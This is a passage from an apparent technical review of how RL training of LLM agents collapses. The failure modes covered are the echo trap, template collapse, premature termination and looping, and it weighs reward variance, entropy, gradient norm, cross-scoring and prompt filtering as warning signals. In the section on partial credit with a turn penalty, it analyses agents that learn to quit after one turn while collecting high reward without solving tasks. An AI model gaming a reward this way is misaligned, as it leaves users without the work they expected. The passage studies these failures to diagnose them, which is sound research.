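These categories overlap as written. An attempt that ends after two turns with no edit and no reward fits the first two, and one that spends 70 turns reading files without editing fits the last two. The paper gives only the combined count of 194 filtered attempts, not the number that were echo traps.

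The third rule also doesn't check for repetition, only for length and failure, although Chen and colleagues describe the long turns as repetitive. It includes an agent that tries seventy different ideas on a hard bug and fails, but excludes one that runs the same command forty times and gives up.

### Two meanings of one term

Wang and colleagues use the term for a change in the model over training, whereas the filter in *EvoTrainer* applies it to a single long, failed attempt. The Bandit agent can't meet the filter's rule because its attempts have only one turn. The software agent doesn't clearly meet Wang and colleagues' definition, because its score was still rising at the last reported step and the table doesn't measure how similar its reasoning was between tasks.

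Agents can also repeat themselves within an attempt when the trajectory isn't long. In a WebShop trace from *RAGEN*, a 0.5-billion-parameter agent looking for a beige pillow wrote on turns 2, 3 and 9 the same sentence about searching. After writing it on turn 9, the agent clicked on black.

Chen and colleagues' next runs produced a uniformity much closer to the first meaning. To shorten the attempts, they multiplied the correctness reward by

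1 − 0.3 × turns / turn limit

They tried this with a correctness reward that rose in steps and with a continuous one. Both runs ended with one-turn attempts, a score near zero and almost no differences in reward within groups. A control run with the continuous reward but no length factor still averaged 39.0 turns and scored 26.5 at step 350. The length factor had replaced long failures with short ones, which would never trigger the 60-turn rule.

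### How reward keeps repetition going

Partial credit helps explain those one-turn attempts. In the run with the continuous reward, the average correctness reward was 0.910 at step 175, even though the agent solved no tasks, probably because the existing code passed most of the tests. Ignoring the other reward terms, an agent that stopped after one turn received about 0.91. A complete fix received 0.85 if it used half the turn limit and 0.70 if it used all of it. Solving the task therefore earned a higher reward than stopping after one turn only if it took less than about 30% of the limit. The control run had the same partial credit but didn't collapse, so partial credit was harmful only when combined with the penalty for using turns.

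By then, 97.4% of groups had no useful difference in reward, so the reward hardly pushed the agent to stop less often.

A steady reward can also keep an agent from a better but riskier choice. Suppose 15 of 16 attempts at Bandit choose Phoenix and get 0.15, and one chooses Dragon. A single attempt that differs from 15 identical ones always gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.87, in one direction or the other, however large the difference in reward. Dragon wins 25% of the time, so its average advantage is

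0.25 × 3.87 − 0.75 × 3.87 ≈ −1.94

GRPO discourages Dragon, the better arm, because standardising the rewards removes information about how much larger Dragon's wins are than its losses. If 15 attempts choose Dragon and one chooses Phoenix, Phoenix gets an average advantage of about −0.15. The arm chosen more often tends to stay dominant, but the pull towards Phoenix, the safe arm, is much stronger.

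These figures are calculated from the formula and the stated rewards, not measured. The pull cannot have been decisive in *RAGEN*, because the agent Wang and colleagues describe favoured the safe arm early in training but later moved to the risky one. It might still partly explain why PPO, which doesn't standardise in this way, did better on Bandit.

*DeLoop* (2026) provides evidence that training leaves existing loops in place when the rewards within a group are equal. The untrained Qwen3-8B agent looped in 57.3% of tasks when it had to summarise its history to 4,096 tokens. GRPO with a reward for exactly matching a reference action lowered this only to 52.7%. Only 2.7% of groups contained any difference in reward, so there was little signal to learn from. Penalising each looping action lowered the rate to 15.0%, compared with 47.3% for a single reward covering the whole episode.

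Agents can loop even without training. One untrained agent looped in 29.0% of tasks when it could see its full history and in 64.7% when it kept a summary of 2,048 tokens. An agent that has lost the record of a failed search may run it again. A study of repetition therefore needs to measure how often the agent loops before training, under the same context limits.

### Could the reward be right?

Another explanation is that the reward does discourage repetition but other updates outweigh it. *RLVMR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that rewarding only final success often reinforces flawed or inefficient reasoning, but Liu and colleagues disagree. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, they found repeated actions more often in failed attempts than in successful ones, so GRPO should on balance have discouraged them. But when they returned to points where the agent had repeated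 itself and sampled 10 responses at each, the share of cases with at least 5 repetitions rose during training.

Liu and colleagues attribute this repetition to what they call gradient coupling. Successive turns in ALFWorld have almost the same input and few possible actions, so rewarding the agent for opening a drawer when that is useful can also make it more likely to open one when it is pointless. To check this, they trained the model for one step on one input-action pair and measured the probabilities of others. The probabilities shifted noticeably, most of all for the same action after a different input.

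Their model treats this spillover as a constant push, c, against the correction from the action's own reward, r × q(1 − q), where q is the action's probability and r is the added risk of failure. If r is 0.2, the correction peaks at 0.05 when q is 0.5. With c at 0.03, an action that starts below a probability of about 0.82 settles near 0.18, while one that starts above 0.82 keeps becoming more likely. With c above 0.05, the action keeps becoming more likely from any starting point. The threshold in this model therefore depends on c and r, although Liu and colleagues call everything above 0.5 the danger zone. A repeated action that wastes a turn without often causing failure has a small r, so even a weak push can sustain it.

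The push should fade as the useful action becomes nearly certain, because that action's advantage then shrinks. Liu and colleagues observed bad actions declining at that stage, although some remained very likely. Adding training to classify actions as good or bad raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average success on ALFWorld from 80.8% to 86.5%. This training should separate similar situations inside the model, so the gain fits their explanation, but success rate is only indirect evidence for it. The one-step experiment shows that coupling exists but does not establish that it caused the rise in repetition.

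### When is repetition just a good routine?

Agents can repeat themselves often in an environment that similar agents mostly solve. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) found that an agent trained with GiGPO spent 45.31% of its steps in ALFWorld on repetition, compared with 11.53% for a method designed to encourage useful exploration. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, GiGPO agents solved an average of 87.0% or 92.4% of ALFWorld tasks, depending on model size. The two studies used separate runs. In the first, a step counts as repetitive if either the action or the observation has appeared before, so walking back through a room to fetch something could count.

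Longer attempts can come with higher or lower accuracy, so length alone is not a reliable sign of trajectory collapse. *ECHO: Prune To Act, Trace To Learn* (2026) compared search agents trained with GRPO and with SUPO, a method that lets agents continue from summaries of their earlier work. On one model, SUPO's attempts grew to an average of 62.5 turns and its accuracy reached 36.1%, while GRPO's attempts were shorter and its accuracy was 28.9%. On Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, SUPO's attempts also grew rapidly, but its accuracy fell to 13.3% by step 50, while GRPO reached 22.9%.

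An agent can become more decisive and still vary its actions. *ECHO: Learning Epistemically Adaptive Language Agents* (2026) trained agents to narrow down a set of candidates by asking questions. Entropy fell during training, but the agents continued to ask a wide range of questions. Over three seeds, they resolved 66.1% of episodes, compared with 17.1% for agents trained using GRPO with one reward per episode, and took fewer turns.

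Whether a routine does harm depends on whether other actions would earn more and whether the agent can adapt when the situation changes. Experimenters can check the first with the test for premature stopping, substituting a different action for the extra turn. To check the second, they can change the task so that the routine becomes wrong. Wang and colleagues did this using a stabilised version of their training. They trained an agent on one pair of arms, named Teacher and Engineer, and tested it on another, named Librarian and Trader. It chose the better arm every time when the names were a good guide, but only 67.58% of the time when they were misleading. An agent trained without written reasoning scored 81.25% and 56.25% respectively, so the reasoning still helped in both tests even though it had become much shorter during training.

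## Which measurements warn of collapse, and which can mislead?

Testing an agent on a reversed version of its task can show that its routine no longer fits, but most tasks have no such version. During training, people usually watch reward variance, gradient norm and entropy instead. Each can change for reasons unrelated to collapse, and none directly measures what the agent does.

### Reward variance

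Reward variance is the spread of rewards among attempts at the same prompt, averaged over prompts. *RAGEN* uses the standard deviation, while *RAGEN-2* uses its square. If every attempt scores 0 or 1 and a share p of them succeed, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). This is 0.5 when half the attempts succeed, and 0.22 when either 5% or 95% do. A falling value means that attempts at the same prompt are earning more similar rewards. The agent may be repeating one failing routine, or it may have learned the task. In *RAGEN-2*, the number of prompts with zero variance rose as the agent improved.

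Reward variance can also stay high while an agent does the same thing every time. In Bandit, an agent that always chooses Dragon, the risky arm, has a reward standard deviation of 0.43. The figure is 0.31 for an agent that splits its choices evenly and 0 for one that always chooses Phoenix. Any random environment creates this problem, because it adds differences in reward that don't come from the agent's choices.

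The table gives the timings from *RAGEN*. The reward columns are for PPO. *RAGEN* lists the gradient spikes only by task, so reading across a row assumes that they come from the same runs as the rewards.

| Task | Spread of rewards | Mean reward | Gradient spikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Falls sharply at step 40 | Collapses at step 90 | Step 90 |
| Bandit | Lowest around step 70 | Peaks at step 120 | Step 170 |
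| Sokoban | Collapses near step 10 | Collapses near step 10 | Step 110 |

The clearest warning came in Frozen Lake, where the spread fell 50 steps before the collapse. But performance was near its best at that point, so a trainer could have mistaken the drop for success. In Sokoban, the spread gave no warning because it collapsed at the same time as the mean.

In Bandit, the spread in rewards reached its low point before the agent performed best. Always choosing Phoenix, the safe arm, gives the lowest possible spread, and moving to Dragon raises both the spread and the average reward. The low point may therefore reflect a period when the agent favoured Phoenix. If so, stopping the run at step 70 would have prevented the agent from learning the better strategy.

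Three tasks are too few to show how often the spread falls without a later collapse. Wang and colleagues do report one case that fits their account, WebShop, where training went well and the spread stayed high.

A fixed threshold for reward variance won't transfer between tasks, since the reward for success is 10 in Sokoban and 1 in Frozen Lake. *RAGEN-2* instead stops a run when the variance stays below 10% of its early average for five iterations in a row, or when validation success stays below 1% for five evaluations. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, all prompts are equally hard, and the agent starts with a 20% success rate. The variance starts at 0.16, so the limit is 0.016. The variance falls below that if the success rate drops under 1.6% or rises above 98.4%, so the variance rule would also stop a run in which the agent had nearly mastered the task.

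The variance also depends on the prompts. If a task is far too easy or far too hard, the variance is low from the beginning. With only 8 prompts in a batch, as in *RAGEN*, a few unusually easy ones can also lower it for a single step. Measuring it on a fixed set of prompts avoids this.

### Gradient norm

The gradient has one entry for each model parameter, and its norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. With two parameters and a gradient of (3, 4), the norm is 5. A spike in the norm means that the current batch would change the parameters by an unusually large amount, but it doesn't show whether the change would be good. Wang and colleagues note that spikes often accompany sudden shifts in behaviour or unstable rewards, and a sudden shift can be an improvement.

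They also describe gradient-norm spikes as the point after which recovery is unlikely. But in the table, the spikes come no earlier than the trouble in mean reward: at the same step in Frozen Lake, 50 steps after the peak in Bandit, and about 100 steps after the collapse in Sokoban. In Deng and colleagues' search runs, the gradient also stayed stable while correct responses were already losing probability. The gradient norm is therefore more useful for confirming a collapse than for predicting one.

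A moderate gradient norm doesn't show that the agent is learning. In *RAGEN-2*, prompts with almost no reward variance still produced sizeable gradients. Gradients from different groups in a batch can also cancel, which the norm of their average doesn't show. If one group's gradient is (3, 4) and another's is (−3, −4), their average is zero.

Several settings change the gradient norm without any change in the agent. Summing the loss over tokens instead of averaging it makes the norm grow with response length. Quadrupling the number of independent attempts in a batch roughly halves the noisy part of the gradient. Many trainers also cap the norm before each update. If they log it after the cap, an explosion looks like a flat line at the cap.

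### Entropy has no single reading

At each position in a response, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The entropy at that position is −Σ p ln p, and trainers usually average it over all the tokens the model wrote. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 give 0.20.

Average token entropy depends on which tokens a response contains. On Bandit, the agent's reasoning shortened from 66.0 tokens to 17.6. If each reasoning token had an entropy of 1 throughout, and the response also contained 12 formatting tokens with entropy near 0, the average would fall from 0.85 to 0.59 even though the model was as uncertain about its reasoning as before. Changing the sampling temperature can also alter measured entropy.

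Even when entropy reflects a real change, the direction doesn't show whether the change is good.

| What is happening | Entropy |
|---|---|
| The agent falls into the echo trap | Can fall |
| A search agent's correct responses lose probability | Rises before the collapse |
| The agent's reasoning turns into templates | Can stay stable |
| The agent learns to ask better questions | Falls |

*RAGEN*'s introduction lists a drop in entropy as a sign of the echo trap. Its results section instead links collapsed reasoning to rapid increases or erratic changes in entropy, as with GRPO on Bandit and Sokoban, and says that entropy should decline steadily when learning goes well. Both patterns could occur in one run if the reasoning first narrows and then breaks down, but a trainer would need to know which stage the run had reached to interpret the entropy.

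The healthy case comes from *ECHO*, where agents have ten turns to identify a secret number by asking about its properties. One set got credit for each turn based on how many candidates the answer eliminated. The other used GRPO, with one total reward per episode. Both started from the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and the figures below are averages over three seeds and the last 100 training steps.

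| | Credit per turn | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.171 | 0.663 |
| Episodes resolved | 66.1% | 17.1% |
| Candidates eliminated per turn | 12.9 | 10.5 |
| Repeated questions | 0.26% | 2.31% |

A trainer who treated low entropy as a sign of collapse would have rejected the better of two sets of agents. The set with about a quarter of the other's entropy solved nearly four times as many episodes, and in a separate evaluation it resolved 45.3% of episodes against 14.7%. Lower entropy didn't necessarily cause the improvement, because the two sets learned from different credit signals.

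These agents had settled on something close to binary search. In the evaluation, 60.7% of the clues they received were about the number's range. A yes-or-no question that puts a share p of the remaining candidates on one side eliminates 2p(1 − p) of them on average, which is half for an even split and 32% for a split of 20% and 80%. The best questions therefore split the candidates evenly, and they have similar wording with a different number each time. A measure of text similarity might flag them as a template, even though each question depends on the previous answers.

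### Does the reasoning depend on the question?

The identity from *RAGEN-2* explains why entropy alone can't separate these cases:

H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z | X)

Entropy measures usually estimate only H(Z | X), the variety of the reasoning Z for a given input X. They don't measure I(X; Z), the mutual information between input and reasoning, which can fall to zero while H(Z | X) stays the same.

Wang and colleagues name the four combinations.

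| | Reasoning depends on the input | Reasoning ignores the input |
|---|---|---|
| Varied for one input | Diverse reasoning | Template collapse |
| Uniform for one input | Compressed reasoning | Low-entropy collapse |

The questions of the binary-search agents resemble the compressed case, while the "pick arm Dragon" traces resemble low-entropy collapse. Entropy is low in both.

The trainer can't calculate I(X; Z) exactly for long texts, so *RAGEN-2* estimates it with a matching test called cross-scoring. For each piece of reasoning, the model computes how probable that text would be as a response to each prompt in the batch. If the reasoning depends on the prompt, it should be most probable under the prompt that produced it.

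This example uses three questions, one about the Danish king, one about who first isolated a chemical element, and one about the river that runs through Vienna. The scores below are invented log-probabilities, where a number closer to zero means a more probable text.

| Agent | Reasoning written for | Score under king | Score under element | Score under river | Best match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
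| Responds to the question | King | −12 | −30 | −28 | King |
| Responds to the question | Element | −31 | −11 | −29 | Element |
| Responds to the question | River | −27 | −30 | −13 | River |
| Uses templates | King | −9.0 | −9.1 | −9.2 | King |
| Uses templates | Element | −10.0 | −10.1 | −10.2 | King |
| Uses templates | River | −11.0 | −11.1 | −11.2 | King |

The test matches all three of the first agent's texts to the right question, but only one of the second agent's three, which is no better than guessing. Chance accuracy is 1.56% with 64 prompts but would be 12.5% with the 8 prompts per batch in the study's main training runs, so an accuracy figure means little without the number of prompts.

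*RAGEN-2* also uses a continuous version, which compares a text's score under its own prompt with the logarithm of its average probability under all the prompts. For the first agent's reasoning about the king, this gives

−12 − ln[(e⁻¹² + e⁻³⁰ + e⁻²⁸) / 3] ≈ ln 3 ≈ 1.10

For the second agent's three texts, the values are about 0.10, 0 and −0.10, which average to roughly zero.

The score can be no higher than the natural logarithm of the number of prompts, which is 4.16 for 64 prompts. One version divides the score by the length of the text, so its maximum rises when reasoning gets shorter. On Sokoban in *RAGEN*, reasoning shrank from 307.1 tokens to 89.5. With 64 prompts, that would raise the maximum score per token from 0.014 to 0.046, so the shorter text could score higher without depending more on the question. The maximum for matching accuracy does not change with length.

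An agent could also do well on the test by copying the question. "The question is about a king of Denmark, so I will break it into parts" is easy to match, but the plan is as empty as before. Later turns have a similar weakness because their input includes the agent's earlier reasoning, so repeating a distinctive sentence from turn 2 in turn 3 could identify the context. Some versions avoid this second problem by scoring only the first turn.

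### How strong is the evidence for cross-scoring?

When Wang and colleagues tracked training without their remedy, matching accuracy fell well before task success did, as an early warning should, while entropy stayed high.

They also compared runs with different entropy bonuses, KL penalties and prompt filters, using Spearman correlation to check whether runs that ranked higher on each measure also ranked higher on task success. A smoothed version of the mutual-information estimate had a correlation of +0.39 with task success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for the entropy measures.

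A correlation of +0.39 is moderate and would be significant at the 5% level only with about 26 or more independent runs. It is also the best result from a family of related estimates, so a new set of runs would probably give a lower value. The entropy correlation of −0.14 would need about 200 runs, so it only weakly supports the study's claim that entropy points in the wrong direction. The choice of runs could also have contributed to the entropy result, because some runs deliberately raised entropy, and raising it too high made training collapse.

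The table shows how far the two can diverge in three Sokoban runs with a 3-billion-parameter model. It gives matching accuracy at the point when each run's success peaked.

| Rule for choosing prompts | Peak success | Matching accuracy | Collapsed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 0.54 | Yes |
| Variance at least 20% of the batch maximum | 45% | 0.36 | No |
| Based on response length | 16% | 0.91 | Yes |

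The most successful of these runs had the lowest matching accuracy, and the least successful had the highest. Cross-scoring is worth logging because it measures something entropy can't, but the evidence doesn't justify stopping a run because of a low score alone.

### Counting what the agent does

Simple counts of behaviour are often easier to interpret, provided that the trainer separates cases that an average would mix. Suppose half of an agent's attempts succeed in 3 turns each and the other half fail after 5, so the average is 4 turns. The average could later fall to 3.4 because 80% of attempts now succeed in 3 turns and 20% still fail after 5, or because half still fail, but now after 3.8 turns. Only the second change suggests that the agent gives up sooner, and the trainer can detect it by averaging turns separately for successes and failures.

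Recording why each attempt stopped helps explain such a change. The trainer can log whether the agent answered, declined to answer, ran out of turns or tokens, wrote a void turn that ended the attempt, or was still working when a controller stopped it. If failures that used to reach the turn limit now end in early wrong answers, premature termination becomes a more likely explanation. The trainer can test this directly by making the agent continue from a sample of those answers.

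The trainer needs at least three measurements of tool calls: the number per attempt, the share with valid syntax, and the share that run successfully. An agent can keep its share of valid calls high by making only a few easy ones. Correctly formatted output can also contain empty reasoning. In *RAGEN-2*, some runs kept near-perfect format validity while the mutual-information estimate was low.

Void turns need to be counted before any filtering, because a trainer that discards trajectories containing them and logs only the rest will always report none. Separate counts for empty messages, broken calls, and prose with neither a call nor an answer also help identify the cause. A rise in empty messages suggests a problem with message endings, while a rise in broken calls could come from a token limit that cuts them off.

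Counting repeated calls is easy but misses many wasted calls. In *ECHO*, the GRPO agents rarely repeated a question by the end of training, but in a separate evaluation, 39.2% of their new questions eliminated no candidates, compared with 18.6% for agents trained with per-turn credit. A search agent can also waste turns by rewording a query and getting the same passages back. Counting the new documents each search returns would detect this.

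Even the rate of wasted turns can mislead. The study also tested a reference program that knew the secret number and always chose the question that would eliminate the most candidates. It resolved 86.2% of episodes, nearly twice the rate of the agents trained with per-turn credit, yet 29.6% of its new questions eliminated no candidates, a higher share than for those agents.

Groups with equal rewards fall into three kinds: every attempt succeeds, every attempt fails, or every attempt earns the same partial credit. The first is usually a good sign. The third can hide an agent that quits early, as in the software runs from *EvoTrainer*, where one-turn attempts earned high partial credit without solving a task. The total number of equal-reward groups also falls as groups get larger, so it isn't comparable between runs with different group sizes.

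Reasoning length is a weaker signal. Wang and colleagues call its decline a behavioural signature of template collapse, but on Sokoban reasoning length fell both with and without their remedy.

These counts are comparable over time only if the prompts, turn limit and sampling temperature stay fixed. *RAGEN* uses 256 prompts. With one attempt per prompt and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so a small change between checkpoints could be due to chance. The untrained model should go through the same evaluation.

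The table matches each failure to the measurements most likely to reveal it, and to ones that can look normal while it happens.

| Failure | Measurements that reveal it | Measurements that can look normal |
|---|---|---|
| Premature termination | Early wrong answers with turns left; higher success when the agent has to continue | Valid-call rate; average turns |
| Interaction collapse | Fewer calls per attempt, with more reasoning in text | Mean reward; void turns |
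| Echo trap | Increasingly similar reasoning across attempts, followed by lower success | Reward variance in random environments; mean reward at first |
| Template collapse | Matching accuracy near chance | Entropy; format validity |
| Malformed or empty turns | Void turns by type, counted before filtering | Average turns |
| Correct responses losing probability | Log-probability of a fixed set of correct responses | Mean reward and gradient norm at first |
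| Loops within an attempt | Repeated calls and searches that return nothing new, compared with the untrained model | Valid-call rate |
| Declining quality of tool calls | Share of calls that run successfully | Share of attempts with at least one call |

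## Does discarding some prompts and trajectories prevent collapse?

Leaving some data out of each update has delayed or prevented collapse in several experiments, but the evidence for why it works is weaker. Prompt filtering drops every attempt at a question, usually because they all earned similar rewards. Trajectory masking drops a single attempt that went wrong, for example through a void turn, and still trains on the other attempts at that question. *RAGEN* uses the term "trajectory filtering" for ranking and dropping prompts, while Xue and colleagues use it for dropping individual attempts.

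Suppose one attempt at the Danish question succeeds, two give wrong answers and one stops mid-query. Prompt filtering would probably keep all four, because their rewards differ, while masking would drop only the broken attempt. If the first attempt failed too, prompt filtering would drop all four, and masking would still drop only the broken one.

### Keeping the prompts with mixed results

Wang and colleagues tested prompt filtering in the *RAGEN* environments. After each round of sampling, their trainer keeps a fixed share of the prompts, choosing those whose rewards have the highest standard deviation. With PPO on Frozen Lake, keeping 75% of prompts extended stable training from 100 steps to 140, and keeping 50% avoided collapse. Filtering helped GRPO only modestly. They made keeping 25% the default, or two of the eight prompts in a batch, but warn that this may be too aggressive for some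 tasks.

The filter is one part of StarPO-S, a stabilised version of the paper's training method that also uses a critic, removes the KL penalty and raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28. Together, these changes delayed collapse and raised success compared with the original method, but that comparison can't show how much the filter contributed. The test of different keep rates is better evidence of the filter's effect because it varies only the filter. In separate PPO runs, removing the KL penalty and raising the clipping limit also delayed collapse and improved peak success.

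Part of the filter's benefit may come from making fewer updates. Each round in *RAGEN* produces 128 trajectories and each update uses 32, so an unfiltered round has four updates. Keeping 75% of prompts leaves enough data for three. If a step is one round and the update size stayed at 32, the unfiltered run collapsed after about 400 updates and the 75% run after about 420. The 50% run would have made 400 updates by the 200-round limit, so it might have collapsed with more training. Comparing the filter with dropping the same number of prompts at random would show how much the choice of prompts matters.

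Filtering helped least on WebShop, where rewards already varied widely within most groups. Wang and colleagues expect it to help most when many prompts are far too easy or far too hard, because attempts at such a prompt earn nearly equal rewards.

### Why equal rewards might do harm

Even when all attempts at a prompt earn the same reward, the KL penalty and entropy bonus still change the model. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues argue that these two terms, known as regularisers, cause template collapse when the reward signal is weak. They divide the update for a prompt into a task gradient, which comes from rewards, and a regulariser gradient. The task gradient has an upper limit:

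size of task gradient ≤ √(reward variance) × C

C measures how strongly the probabilities of the attempts respond to changes in the model's parameters. The table gives an invented example in which C is 1, the regulariser gradient has a size of 0.1, and each attempt scores 0 or 1. The last column shows the size of the regulariser gradient divided by the sum of the two gradients' sizes.

| Success rate | Reward variance | Largest possible task gradient | Smallest possible regulariser share |
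|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 17% |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.22 | 31% |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 50% |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 100% |

According to this argument, the regularisers act the same way whatever the question. When they dominate, the agent's reasoning drifts towards templates that ignore the question. If 30% of its reasoning comes from such a template, the mutual information between question and reasoning falls by at least 30%. Reasoning can still vary between attempts at the same question, because the entropy bonus encourages variety.

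To test this, Wang and colleagues sorted prompts into six equal groups by reward variance and measured the task and regulariser gradients in each. The task gradient grew with reward variance, while the regulariser gradient stayed about the same.

### Is the regulariser really to blame?

The study's main text and plot caption give incompatible accounts of these measurements. According to the main text, the task gradient nearly vanishes for the prompts with the lowest variance, so regularisers drive almost the whole update. According to the caption, these prompts still have substantial task gradients, but the gradients carry almost no useful signal. If the caption is right, much of the harmful noise comes from the reward part of the update, and the regularisers may matter less.

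PPO could produce the pattern in the caption. If all 16 attempts at a question score 0 but the critic predicted 0.2, every token gets an advantage of about −0.2. Over infinitely many attempts, these penalties would cancel, because training can't make every possible response less likely. In a sample of 16 they don't fully cancel, and the remainder pushes the model in a random direction. The upper limit above doesn't rule this out, because it assumes a baseline equal to the true average reward and describes the average gradient, not the gradient from one sample.

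GRPO avoids this problem because exactly equal rewards give advantages of zero. But nearly equal rewards cause a different problem, because GRPO divides by their standard deviation. The advantages then have the same spread for every prompt, so the limit on the task gradient no longer shrinks with reward variance. An appendix to *RAGEN-2* shows that noise grows as that variance shrinks. If random differences in reward stay the same size and the total variance halves, the minimum noise in the gradient estimate doubles.

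Setting the weights of the KL penalty and entropy bonus to zero would test the regulariser explanation. The regulariser share would then be zero for every prompt, which would remove this cause of template collapse. Filtering might still help, because noise in the task gradient would remain.

The evidence is mixed. Filtering raised DAPO's average peak success by 2.9 points. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that has no KL penalty and already discards groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. The gain suggests filtering can help without a KL penalty, although the study's general settings include a small entropy bonus.

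The KL penalty also depends on the question, because it compares the agent with a reference model on the same input. If the reference model writes about Danish history when asked about a Danish king, the penalty pulls the agent towards doing the same. Another appendix to *RAGEN-2* proves that an agent close enough to its reference model keeps a similar level of mutual information. In the paper's training curves, estimates of mutual information stayed stable in runs that used KL or entropy regularisation as a remedy, but fell sharply in the baseline. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that regularisers stop the agent's output from depending on the question.

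The entropy bonus is a more plausible cause. Mutual information is the total variety of reasoning minus its average variety within a question. If a bonus raises variety within each question by 1 bit but total variety by only 0.4 bits, mutual information falls by 0.6 bits. This doesn't show that a bonus of ordinary size has this effect.

### When the environment creates the variance

In a random environment, rewards can vary even when an agent makes the same choice in every attempt, like the one that always chooses Dragon in Bandit. A filter would rank such prompts highly, although there is nothing to learn from the differences in reward.

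*RAGEN-2* also gives an upper limit on the ratio of signal to noise:

signal-to-noise ratio ≤ √G × √(reward variance) / σ

G is the number of attempts and σ is the standard deviation of the random part of the reward. When all the variance comes from the environment, the two standard deviations are equal, so the limit with 16 attempts is 4, but the true ratio is 0. High reward variance is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a strong signal in a noisy task.

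Wang and colleagues tested the effect of noise by varying the randomness of Frozen Lake from 0% to 100%. Filtering kept a clear advantage up to 50% but lost it at 80% to 100%. They regard this as confirming a prediction of their account. It is a weak test, because an agent's choices hardly matter in an almost completely random environment, so every training method should score similarly.

The ordinary version of Frozen Lake in this study is also much less random than the one in *RAGEN*. The intended move happens 98% of the time, compared with a third of the time in the earlier study. The filter's main results therefore provide little evidence of how it performs on very noisy tasks.

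### How the newer filter chooses prompts

*RAGEN* keeps a fixed share of prompts. The main filter in *RAGEN-2* instead adds prompts in order of reward variance, highest first, until they account for a target share of the batch's total. Suppose the target is 90% and four prompts, with rewards of 0 or 1, have success rates of about 50%, 25%, 5% and 1%. The first two account for about 88% of the variance, so the filter also keeps the third and drops only the fourth.

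| Prompt's reward variance | Running total | Reached the target of 0.45? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | No |
| 0.19 | 0.44 | No |
| 0.05 | 0.49 | Yes |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | Already reached |

The total variance is 0.50, so the target is 0.45. The rule keeps three prompts and drops the last. However, the study's software allows a tolerance of 0.01 when it checks the running total. If this tolerance applies directly to the variance, the total of 0.44 after two prompts is exactly on the boundary, and the software might keep only those two.

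A 90% target does not mean keeping 90% of prompts, although one passage in the appendix describes it that way. In one set of Sokoban runs, the filter kept an average of 3.2 out of 8 prompts, and it kept fewer as more prompts lost their variance.

The rule compares prompts only with others in the same batch. If every variance were a hundred times smaller, the rule would keep the same three prompts. It therefore can't detect a batch in which all prompts give a weak signal, unless the trainer sets a minimum variance or first removes prompts with zero variance.

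This comparison can be useful when failed attempts lose a little reward for every turn. In the earlier example of four failures with a penalty of 0.01 per turn, GRPO strongly rewarded the shortest attempt even though the group's reward variance was only 0.0005. If other prompts had variances near 0.25, the filter would drop this group and remove the incentive to quit that it creates.

But the rule can also discard a rare success. Suppose half of the attempts succeed on each of four prompts, while a fifth prompt has one success in 16. The fifth prompt's variance is about 0.06, and the other four add up to 1.00, for a batch total of 1.06. The four easier prompts alone exceed the 90% target of 0.95, so the filter drops the fifth prompt and its only successful attempt. A rule that removes only groups with equal rewards would keep it.

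Filtering also can't correct a habit that already appears in every attempt. If every attempt at a prompt stops after one search and gets the same score, the filter drops the whole group, and the agent gets no signal to search again.

### How much did filtering improve results?

*RAGEN-2* tested the filter on Sokoban, Frozen Lake, mathematics questions and Countdown, an arithmetic game. The table gives the average of the highest success rates on these tasks for Qwen2.5-3B.

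| Algorithm | No filter | Variance filter |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 74.5% |
| GRPO | 67.5% | 71.2% |
| DAPO | 67.4% | 70.3% |
| Dr. GRPO | 55.8% | 56.6% |

Most of PPO's improvement came from Sokoban, where success rose by 16.0 points, and Frozen Lake, where it rose by 10.9. Success on Frozen Lake fell by 3.0 points with GRPO. Filtering raised peak success in 30 of the 40 combinations of model, algorithm, input type and task, lowered it in 8 and made no difference in 2.

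These scores are from each run's best checkpoint, so they don't show whether the agent later collapsed. Wang and colleagues checked for collapse in a separate set of Sokoban runs, defining it as validation success ever falling below 1%. The unfiltered run collapsed, but none of the six runs that kept high-variance prompts did.

A run that kept the half of prompts with the lowest variance didn't collapse either, which the signal-to-noise account does not predict. The choice of prompts did affect peak success, which was 29% in this run, 44% when the trainer kept the highest-variance half, and 17% without filtering. Fewer updates are less likely to explain the lack of collapse here than in *RAGEN*, because this study uses smaller minibatches when it filters.

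The best evidence that reward variance matters comes from four more Sokoban runs. Each kept a quarter of the prompts, but the runs differed in which quarter they kept.

| Prompts used | Peak success | Measure of dependence on the input |
|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 21.1% | 0.95 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 |
| Lowest variance | 11.0% | 0.73 |

The two higher-variance quarters gave about twice the success of the two lower-variance quarters. The lowest quarter did slightly better than the third, which contradicts the study's claim that success fell from each quarter to the next, but this difference is too small to matter.

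The size of the benefit is uncertain. The study reports nominally the same Sokoban comparison in several tables, but success without filtering is 12.9%, 15.6% or 17%, and with a 90% target it is 23.6%, 28.9% or 38%. The evaluation uses 512 prompts, so the standard error of a 30% score is about 2 points, and the larger differences must come from training or from settings that the tables don't list. Still, every filtered score is higher than every unfiltered one.

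Wang and colleagues also suggest predicting when filtering will help by dividing the standard deviation of the prompts' variances by their mean. A high ratio means that some prompts give much more varied results than others. The ratio was 1.29 and 1.16 in two Sokoban settings where filtering helped, and 0.33 in a Frozen Lake setting where filtering lowered success by 5.0 points. This makes sense because there is little basis for selecting among prompts with similar variances, but three settings are too few to establish a cutoff.

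Filtering also saves some computation. The trainer still generates every attempt, but it uses fewer of them for the update. On Sokoban, this shortened each training step by 26% to 41%.

### Masking attempts with void turns

*SimpleTIR* masks a whole attempt if it contains a void turn, meaning a turn with neither a complete block of code nor a final answer. Xue and colleagues introduced the rule because void turns were rare in successful attempts but common in those that broke down. They expected it to block the large gradients that improbable tokens cause, and to stop training from penalising good early turns for a later failure.

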